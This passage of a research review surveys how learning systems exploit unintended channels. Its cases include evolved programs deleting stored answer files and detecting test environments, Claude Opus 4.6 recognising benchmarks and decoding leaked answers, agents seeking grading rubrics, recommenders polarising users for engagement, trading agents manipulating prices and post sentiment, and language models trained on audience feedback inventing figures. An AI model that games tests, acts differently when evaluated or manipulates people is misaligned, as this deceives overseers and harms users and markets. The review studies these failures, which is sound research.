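The map was a permitted channel, since F was supposed to pass information to G through it, but nobody had considered how much else it could carry. Chu and colleagues proposed adding an extra layer to the map to store the detail openly, so that F would not need to hide it. The 2019 survey *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* describes a scheme by others that puts the accident to use, with CycleGAN hiding data in images on purpose.

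### Stored answers and recognisable tests

Researchers who evolve programs had long told one another similar stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 of them, collected from the people involved. Many concern faulty physics simulators or badly chosen scores, but a few involve information that the experimenters had not meant to supply.

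GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In some experiments, it scored candidate programs by comparing their output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, which left the test with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the other candidates.

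Krakovna's public spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, appears to include the same episode, but describes GenProg as learning to delete the files and print nothing. If the deletion raised every candidate's score equally, selection would not have favoured the candidate responsible. Lehman and colleagues' account therefore shows that the programs could reach the stored answers, but not that evolution had come to favour tampering with them.

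In a second case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Because the experimenters always alternated food and poison, a network could score perfectly by refusing the next object after food and eating the next one after poison. The experimenters solved the problem by randomising the order.

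Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same.

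Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms now performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could copy itself faster than its parent. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the real environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

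These cases also limit what we can conclude from Bird and Layzell's argument about simulation. A simulated circuit cannot pick up a radio signal that nobody programmed, but software has its own channels that people overlook, such as its file system, the order of its data and the contents of its tests.

### What the anecdotes can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the assumption that a learner will use only the information its designers meant to give it. The cases also show that a learner can use a channel without having a model of it. Ten transistors contain no representation of a radio or a PC, but selection kept the switch settings that scored well, and those settings happened to form a receiver. A designer therefore cannot rule out the use of a channel because the system is too simple to understand it.

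Anecdotes cannot show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues appealed for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments those 90 came from, or how often a search missed an available channel, so the hazard could be common or rare. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprises are common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the survey of practitioners they suggest for future work would be much better evidence.

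Researchers often fix a loophole and never mention it, because papers by convention report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, which makes a loophole look obvious once someone has explained it. And a case is discovered only if somebody looks beyond the score. An oscilloscope revealed Layzell's receivers, but a circuit that took part of its signal from the room and still oscillated acceptably might never have aroused suspicion. Published collections could therefore make the problem look either more or less common than it is.

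The original papers rarely give rates either. Bird and Layzell say only that "some" circuits behaved as receivers. Chu and colleagues are an exception. They found the hidden detail in nearly every photograph, but that rate applies to one method, not to machine learning in general.

More than a dozen entries in the spreadsheet draw on Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections are not independent. The sources also vary in quality. One entry describes a genetic algorithm that classified images by inferring their labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive. This would be an excellent example of an overlooked channel, but the only original source given is a comment on Hacker News, an online forum.

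### How the pattern had changed by 2026

Rogero describes newer systems that look for such routes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, searched for the answers online and decoded them. In the runs Anthropic analysed, two such attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. Ofria's organisms took generations of selection to respond to their test environment, but a language model can identify a test within a single run.

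Blocking a channel has also become less effective. Shuffling food and poison was enough to fix the experiment by Ellefsen and colleagues, but Rogero reports that AI agents that cannot find leaked answers on the web may look for the test's source code, and then for copies on other sites. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked outside systems.

Researchers now measure how often models game tasks, as well as collecting incidents. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to obtain the grading rubric. That figure applies only to this model on these tasks. Studies also disagree about whether more capable models game tasks more often. Rogero cites one that found they generally do, except for GPT models, another that found the same except for Claude models, and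 a third that found the opposite. His list of incidents is a selection of notable cases, so we can't estimate an overall rate from it.

Accidents of this kind still happen. Rogero recalls a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans relied partly on recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

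A case from 2026 involved a channel between successive models. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company then fine-tuned new models on text from models trained this way, and the new models picked up the habit of mentioning these creatures. This required no planning by the earlier models, because their developers carried the text forward.

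## Experiments with simple learners in simulated news feeds and markets

Laboratory accidents show that a learner can find an overlooked channel, but they rarely show which part of its training caused this. To find out, researchers build a small simulated world with a channel the learner could gain from using, then change only the learning method. Because they write the rules of that world, they know what the learner could gain.

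### Two tests for short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues built two simulated worlds to test myopic learners. In both, a learner can accept a slightly worse result now to make its next task easier, and it fails the test if it does. The researchers call the worlds unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single parts of a program.

In one prediction task, the learner guesses two numbers each round, and the simulation then draws both at random from bell curves centred on zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each number is zero. The channel connects one round to the next. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first drops to zero in the following round, making it perfectly predictable.

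If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a guess of g has an expected squared error of 1 + g². An honest learner guesses zero for both and has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that keeps guessing just above 0.5 for the second number has an expected loss of about 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 per round, all of it from the second number.

The first manipulative guess raises the expected loss in its own round from 2 to 2.25. Ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, so it pulls the second guess back towards zero.

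The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. In each round the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the agent did last time, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. An agent with discount factor γ should cooperate only if γ is greater than ½. The agents in the test have a γ of 0, so they should always defect.

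Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means that an agent designed to ignore the future is giving up immediate reward for later reward. Krueger and colleagues count an agent as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects.

Learners with ordinary training passed both tests and almost never used the channel. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, learners in large populations often failed. They failed more often as the population grew and as replacements became more frequent.

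### How a myopic learner comes to serve the future

Population-based training compares learners at the end of an interval, after their earlier actions have had an effect. In the prediction test, a population might contain one manipulative learner, which guesses just above 0.5, while the rest are honest. If each learner gets its own random draws, an honest learner has a 20% chance of ranking in the best fifth on its latest loss and a 20% chance of ranking in the worst fifth. The manipulative learner's chances are about 45% and 11%. The outer process will therefore copy the manipulative learner more often than it replaces it, even though ordinary training keeps pulling its guess back towards zero. A larger population is more likely to contain such an outlier, and shorter intervals give the outer process more opportunities to copy it.

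To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training in the prisoner's dilemma with an outer process that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one, so lengthening the period over which the outer process optimised them was enough to cause this failure.

The length of the interval can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer process was exploiting a correlation between an agent's present action and its previous one. An agent that cooperates with probability c in every round earns (c − 1)/2 on average, which rises with c. Agents that cooperate habitually have usually cooperated in the previous round, so they tend to score well even in a single round, and selection then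 copies their habit as well as their latest action.

In their example, five agents all cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns ½ in its first round while the others earn 0, so the outer process copies it over one of them. The copy then earns ½, but the original has defected twice and earns −½. If we continue with the reward table, both defectors earn −½ in the next round, and copies of the cooperators begin to replace them. In this simplified version, cooperation survives an occasional defector. But it could not spread from a single cooperator among defectors, because that agent would earn −1 in its first round and the outer process would replace it immediately.

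A correlation of this kind can mislead an agent even without an outer process. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. When γ is 0, the estimate is the average reward that followed the action. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

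A Q-learning agent tends to repeat its preferred action many times in a row, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −½, while most of its acts of cooperation follow cooperation and earn 0. Its estimates of the value of each action can then end up close together, and the agent may continue to cooperate because it credits its present action with a reward that its previous action earned.

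Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included those five. The cooperation also persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But the agents always learned to defect unless the experimenters set the agent's previous action to "cooperate" at the start and gave it one artificial memory of defecting twice and earning −½. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence that it would occur in ordinary Q-learning.

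### A news service that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, and a loyalty level that determines how often its users visit. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests.

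The user's type then becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in the top article, or less loyal if that interest is negative. Its interest in that type of article also rises a little. These rules represent two effects described in research on news audiences. People choose outlets that suit their existing views, and repeated exposure to a claim makes it seem more believable.

The loyalty rule alone can substantially change who visits. Each visit adds 0.03 times the user's interest to the loyalty score for that type of user, and the chance of a visit is proportional to e raised to that score. If a type has an interest of 0.8 in what it sees, 100 visits add 2.4 to its score, which multiplies its members' chance of visiting by about 11 relative to a type whose score has not changed. Frequent visitors also get more chances to become loyal, and in the experiments the audience typically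 collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

These changes happen no matter how the recommender is trained, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training would make them faster or larger. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, they trained 20 learners with population-based training and 20 without it, using the same random seeds. Every ten steps, population-based training compared the learners' accuracy and copied the best learners over the worst.

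With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster, and interests moved further overall. Because better recommenders might have more influence whatever the training method, Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at each level of accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They suggest that only fairly capable learners can pick up on the incentive.

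Much of this outcome was built into the simulation, because the researchers wrote the rules for how recommendations affect users. They describe the environment as "an extremely crude representation of reality". Their results held only if the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, which had greatly reduced failures in the unit tests, did not help here.

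### Recommenders that optimise for later clicks

A company might also deliberately use reinforcement learning to train its recommender to maximise engagement over many visits. Large platforms, including YouTube and Facebook, have adopted such methods. The incentive to change users is then not hidden, because the training method counts later clicks.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as manipulating a user's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if changing the user's opinions would raise the expected reward. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect preferences. This second condition is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directed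 influence.

A simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns 1 point per click. The user has a separate probability of clicking on articles from each source. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. The five users range from a "strong left" user, who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, to a "strong right" user with the opposite preferences.

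Articles from the opposing side polarise these users. Each time the recommender shows a right-wing article to a left-wing user, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that exceeds 1 on average, capping the probability at 0.75. The rule draws on field research in which exposure to opposing political views on social media increased polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the rule greatly simplifies that research.

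They trained the recommender with Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.999, so it valued later clicks almost as much as immediate ones. With a left-wing user, it learned a strategy with three phases:

- During roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's politics.
- During the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on.
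- For the rest of the session, it mostly showed left-wing articles to a user who had become more likely to click on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It served the centrist's existing tastes and did not try to polarise that user, whose preferences its recommendations could not change. The centrist works as a control, because a recommender that showed unpopular articles only out of habit or to gather information would probably have shown them to the centrist too. The three phases also appeared with four new users who had not appeared in training.

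An example with an invented factor of 1.1 shows how the strategy gets more clicks. Suppose the recommender shows a user four left-wing and four centrist articles, gets 2 clicks on average, and learns that the user is strongly left-wing. If it uses its remaining 22 recommendations only for left-wing articles, it gets another 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 clicks on average, or 10.8 in total. If it first shows seven right-wing articles, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise the user's interest in left-wing articles to the maximum of 0.75. The last 15 recommendations then bring 11.25 clicks, for a total of about 14.

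Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then keeps showing the source with the most clicks per article. It scored about as well as the learned strategy. They find this especially worrying because it suggests that the recommender learned to polarise its users even though other strategies would have done about as well.

This comparison does not show that a recommender could do as well without polarising anyone, because the baseline polarises users too, as the paper partly acknowledges. Ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side. In the example above, the baseline would earn about 13 clicks, compared with 10.8 for a recommender that never shows opposing articles, and much of that difference would come from accidental polarisation.

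*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares long-term and myopic recommenders in the same simulated world. It represents each user's preference and each article as a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite directions. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble whatever is most common in the current one.

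Users' preferences initially cluster around 130°. Users with preferences around 80° and 270° choose the articles they like best more consistently than users with nearby preferences, and those at 270° do so much more consistently than those at 80°. In a feed with equal numbers of perfectly matching and completely opposite articles, a user at 80° picks a match 88% of the time, for an average engagement of 0.76, while a user at 270° picks one almost every time, for an average of more than 0.99. A recommender can therefore raise engagement by moving users to 270°, although they start much closer to 80°.

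The recommender with reinforcement learning did this. It concentrated users in one small region, far from where they had started. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but much less. Carroll and colleagues also measured how engaging the chosen articles would have been to users who had kept their original preferences, and to users whose preferences had developed under random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation of natural change. The figures are totals for a sequence of recommendations, averaged over 1,000 simulated sequences:

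| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by original preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning achieved by far the most engagement, but users with their original preferences would have got nothing from the same articles. An engagement figure alone would not show this, because it measures how well articles match users' preferences at the time.

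The last row shows a recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained to score well on all three measures at once. Its high scores in the last two columns partly result from training on those measures, so its loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but the penalised recommender got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one and less than the myopic one. A company that judged its recommenders by engagement would choose the one that changed its users most.

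Carroll and colleagues say that they designed the setting so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. Their simulated users must also choose an article from every feed, so they cannot close the app, which would be the simplest way for a real person to penalise a recommender for early recommendations they dislike.

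### Traders that move their own prices

Simulated financial markets allow a cleaner test of whether an optimiser uses its influence, because they can remove the effect of its trades on prices without changing anything else. Takanobu Mizuta did this in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*. His artificial market contains 900 ordinary traders and one AI trader, which follows a fixed list of 800 actions. Each action is to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

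Mizuta's genetic algorithm started with 10,000 random lists of actions and kept the 400 that earned the most. It replaced many of the others with combinations of these, and changed some of their actions at random. After 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets, Mizuta examined the best list.

Mizuta's simulated trader bought heavily near the start, which pushed up the price. The price kept rising although the trader was buying much less, because other traders expected the rise to continue. The trader sold its shares to them at the higher prices. Mizuta valued any shares left at the end at a fixed fundamental value, so the trader could not profit from inflating the price unless it sold its shares before then.

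He then repeated the search with market prices that did not respond to the AI trader. Developers usually test trading programs this way, by running them on historical prices, which is called backtesting. The best list now tended to buy because the price was below the fundamental value, and it did not manipulate the market. The objective and search method were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the manipulation depended on the trader's influence over prices.

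Backtesting hides the incentive to manipulate, but a program trained this way will still move prices when it trades for real. If developers then improve it using its actual profits, the incentive can return.

The other traders in Mizuta's market are very easy to exploit, because anyone who can start an upward trend will find buyers. Each trader forms expectations from the fundamental value, the recent trend and random noise, with random weights. The weight on the trend can be as high as 100, while the other two cannot exceed 1. For a trader with average weights, a recent rise of 1% therefore affects expectations about 100 times as much as a price 1% above the fundamental value.

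The other traders also used the same random numbers in every run, so the algorithm was searching for the best response to one particular set of traders. Mizuta ran the complete experiment only once, and argues that one success is enough to show that the outcome is possible. It is, but one success does not show how easily a trader would find such a strategy with less practice or in a less predictable market.

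Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) study that question in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* Their agent trades over 21 steps and must begin and end with no shares, so it cannot profit just by holding a share whose price happens to rise. A trade of size v permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1, so a trade of 15 shares moves it only 1.31 times as far as a trade of one share. An agent can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell in a few large trades, which push it back down only slightly. Large trades also incur higher costs, which limit this strategy.

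Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding a profitable strategy from the same limited amount of data. One assumed the correct equations for the market, estimated their parameters and calculated the best trades. The other used reinforcement learning and knew nothing about the equations. Random price movements, or volatility, decided which worked better:

- At low volatility, the calculated strategy did better, because the data gave accurate estimates.
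- At intermediate volatility, reinforcement learning found profitable manipulation even with little data, and did better than the calculated strategy.
- At high volatility, neither method found a way to profit from manipulation.

The incentive remained in the noisiest markets because the equations had not changed, but neither method could find it. An agent that behaves well in such a market could start to manipulate prices if the market became calmer or the agent got more data. The study also makes the danger seem less remote than one might infer from Mizuta's 15 million runs, although its market is a simulation whose equations allow manipulation.

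How prices respond to trades seems to matter more than the type of learner. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes agents that learn a four-phase cycle of "accumulate, push, wash, distribute". The cycle appeared with two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier steps and a simpler one with no memory and only 162 parameters. With the same amount of training, they earned average returns of 40% and 50%. According to the paper, however, the cycle depends on the assumption that a trade must be four times as large to move the price twice as far.

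These agents influence prices only by trading. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trader a second channel, much like the public forum in the rumour example. About every 30 seconds, his agent chooses one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for how positive or negative to sound about the company. A small language model turns the second number into a social media post.

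Another simulated trader reads a random sample of posts about once a minute. It uses a separate language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then trades assuming the price will follow the prevailing sentiment. A language model wrote the rest of the posts in the feed about real historical orders on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Byrd kept the whole feed offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

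The agent's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, with no term for posts. Byrd found that the agent still learned to increase its profit by manipulating the tone of posts. The agent cannot read or write. It learned to adjust a number that set the tone, and the language model wrote the misleading arguments. In one example, the agent chose a very positive tone, and the resulting post presented a series of sell orders as evidence that investors were confident in the company.

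The agent's trading skill was limited. In separate tests without posts, Byrd found that it made money on average in all nine securities over the period it had trained on, but lost money on average in five of them later the same day. Learning to influence a predictable reader may therefore be easier than learning to forecast a market.

Byrd made the tone of forum posts one of his agent's two actions and built a reader that would believe the posts, so the agent did not have to discover the forum. The agent had more to discover in an experiment he published in 2022. Some traders in that simulation watched the list of outstanding orders, and an agent that could place and cancel orders learned spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to create a false impression of supply or demand. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and others that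 left the least to discover, because it gave its agent ready-made honest and manipulative actions. That study could show when manipulation is profitable, but not whether an agent would invent it.

### How much depends on the assumed response

The most reliable results from these simulations are comparisons between training methods in the same simulated world. Krueger and colleagues added an outer selection process, Carroll and colleagues extended the period over which a recommender counted engagement, and Mizuta let trades affect prices. After each change, the learner made more use of its influence, and nothing else about the simulated people or traders could explain the difference. An engineer considering any of these changes has reason to check for the same effect in a real system.

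The researchers chose how much influence the learners had, and they chose simulations in which influence would increase the learners' reward. We therefore can't infer from the high rate of manipulation across these studies how common it is elsewhere. A real recommender may have readers whose opinions hardly change, or who become harder to predict when their opinions change.

Readers may also resist a feed that is changing their preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice the change and sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose. Under some conditions, they do better than people who keep responding in the same way, even though they consume less content. In a related model, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the opinion of a user with a fixed clicking pattern settles at a weighted average of their original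 opinion and the position the recommendations started from. To illustrate with invented figures on a scale from −1 to 1, a neutral user who sees articles at 0.8 and gives them a weight of one quarter would end up at 0.2. If the same user gradually stops using the platform, their opinion returns to neutral.

These models are no better tested on real people than models with passive users. But they show that changing the assumption about users can remove most of the long-term effect, even with the same recommender.

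Researchers can replace some assumptions with data. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated interaction histories to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They used only information that a real platform would have (what it showed and what users chose) and an assumption about how preferences determine choices. The network correctly ranked the recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised one would do, predicting a total of 8.91 for the three measures in the table above when the actual total was 6.33.

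The estimate could be checked against the true answer only because the users were simulated. On a real platform, nobody can look up a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative or otherwise undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

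## Language models trained on the reactions of an audience

Byrd's trading agent chose how positive a post should sound, and a separate language model wrote the words. A developer can also train the language model directly on how readers respond. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since a better pitch sells more and a better post gets more likes. The model is then allowed to use the channel, because it is meant to address readers, but it may learn to influence them in ways that nobody intended.

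### Pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning listed in 2026, trained two small open models on the choices of a simulated audience. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. They had three tasks:

- Write a sales pitch from the Amazon description of an electronics product.
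- Write a short campaign speech from a political candidate's biography.
- Write a social media post from a news article.

Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included both success and accuracy as goals. The social media prompt, for example, specified a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

The audience consisted of 20 film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each source text, the model being trained wrote two messages. Every character read both, wrote down its thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. According to the published prompts, the characters saw only the two messages, so they could not check them against the source text.

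El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to make that text more probable. Text feedback does this too, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. The loss for text feedback is

−log π(winner | source) − λ Σ log π(thoughts of character i | source, both messages),

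where π is the probability the model gives to a text, the sum runs over the 20 characters, and λ is 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term refers to whether the message is true.

To measure harm, El and Zou had a stronger model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its source and answer fixed questions. It checked sales messages for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. To detect disinformation, it checked for numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source. It also flagged charged populist language in speeches, and posts that encouraged or glamorised dangerous or illegal acts.

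In one example, a news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a model trained with text feedback wrote a post that gave the number as 80. In another example, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

### Large percentages of small numbers

El and Zou's best-known result is that, when Qwen was trained with text feedback, 7.5% more engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The 7.5% means that the trained model's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of direct comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

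The other two figures are relative changes from low base rates. The share of posts flagged for disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Harmful encouragement rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, or about three more posts in 1,024.

The paper's abstract also reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In both cases, the gain and the harms come from different training runs. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback, and amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The gain in vote share also comes from Llama with text feedback, but both election harms come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points.

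The full results, in percentages, are:

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins against original | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: wins against original | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
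| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: wins against original | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers. Qwen's sales pitches also did not show a trade-off, because misrepresentation rose by about half while the pitches won hardly any more often.

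Some of these differences may be due to chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of the automated judge, which shows how consistent the judge is but not whether a second training run would produce the same result. They also repeated the experiment with another audience and measured the original models again. The disinformation rate on social media was 2.70% for Qwen and 5.86% for Llama, compared with 1.66% and 7.78% the first time. The original models had not learned from either audience, so these gaps presumably reflect variation between batches of posts.

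Llama's apparent improvement is only slightly larger than the gap between its two baselines, and several of the increases in the table are smaller than the corresponding gaps. The disinformation result for Qwen with text feedback is more reliable, because the rate was 4.79% with both audiences, well above either baseline.

### How an audience can teach a model to invent

An audience can reward made-up claims even if it can't tell that they are made up. Suppose that 2% of a model's posts contain an invented figure, and that these posts beat ordinary ones 70% of the time because they sound more specific. If the model writes posts in pairs and the audience picks a winner from each, 2.8% of the winners will contain an invented figure. A model trained to imitate the winners will invent figures slightly more often. If the advantage stayed the same, the proportion would reach 5.4% after three rounds.

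Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the proportion of a rare feature in the training examples, even if posts with that feature always win. Qwen's disinformation rate rose by a factor of 2.4 with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9 with text feedback. Chance could explain part of the rise beyond a factor of two. The model may also have learned something broader, such as that readers like concrete numbers. Most numbers in the winning posts could have come from the articles, but a model that has learned to include more numbers will sometimes make one up when the article has none.

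The instruction to stay faithful to the facts did not prevent this, because it was also in the prompt during training. Whenever a winning post contained an invented number, training made the model more likely to respond to that instruction by inventing numbers. Nothing in the loss penalised invented numbers. The original models already disobeyed the instruction occasionally, so the audience had violations to select.

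### Small models, artificial audiences and automated judges

One objection to the automated judge is that it may be inaccurate. El and Zou checked it by labelling 20 examples by hand for each of the five measures. The judge's labels matched theirs on 18 of the 20 for four measures and on 16 for harmful encouragement. But only ten examples per measure were clean, which is too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. A rate that size would matter because the judge flags only 1.66% of posts in total.

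The other objection is that the disinformation measure effectively counts posts with unsupported numbers, whether or not those numbers are false. It would count a correct number that the model remembered from elsewhere as disinformation, but would miss an invented quotation.

The audience was artificial too, and changing it weakened the results. In the repeat experiment, El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models still beat the original models. Averaged across models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%.

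El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In 925 choices by 38 participants, people preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty of the result. More importantly, the experiment shows that training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that people preferred the deceptive ones. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

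A larger study with human participants, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found a similar trade-off. It involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Where additional training made models more persuasive, it also put more information in their replies and tended to make them less accurate. This fits the idea that audiences reward specific claims they cannot easily check. The trade-off is not inevitable, however, because one form of fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without a clear effect on persuasiveness.

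People may prefer a model that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) allowed several frontier models to lie and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories. Participants rated the models that promoted a theory as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked it, and trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward falsehood. However, the experiment did not involve such training, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs.

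The objection about model size is harder to answer. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini for sales and social media, but they report only how often it won, not whether it became more deceptive. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task as unsafe. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning for persuasion alone again produced unrequested misaligned behaviour, which safeguards reduced. This makes it less likely that El and Zou's finding was peculiar to their training method, but it does not show how the strongest models of 2026 would behave. A stronger model may follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, but it may also be better at working out what its readers want to hear.

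### Users who reward bad advice

El and Zou trained their models on the majority's choice, so training did not reward the models for treating readers differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the model received information about each user. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations with simulated users. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

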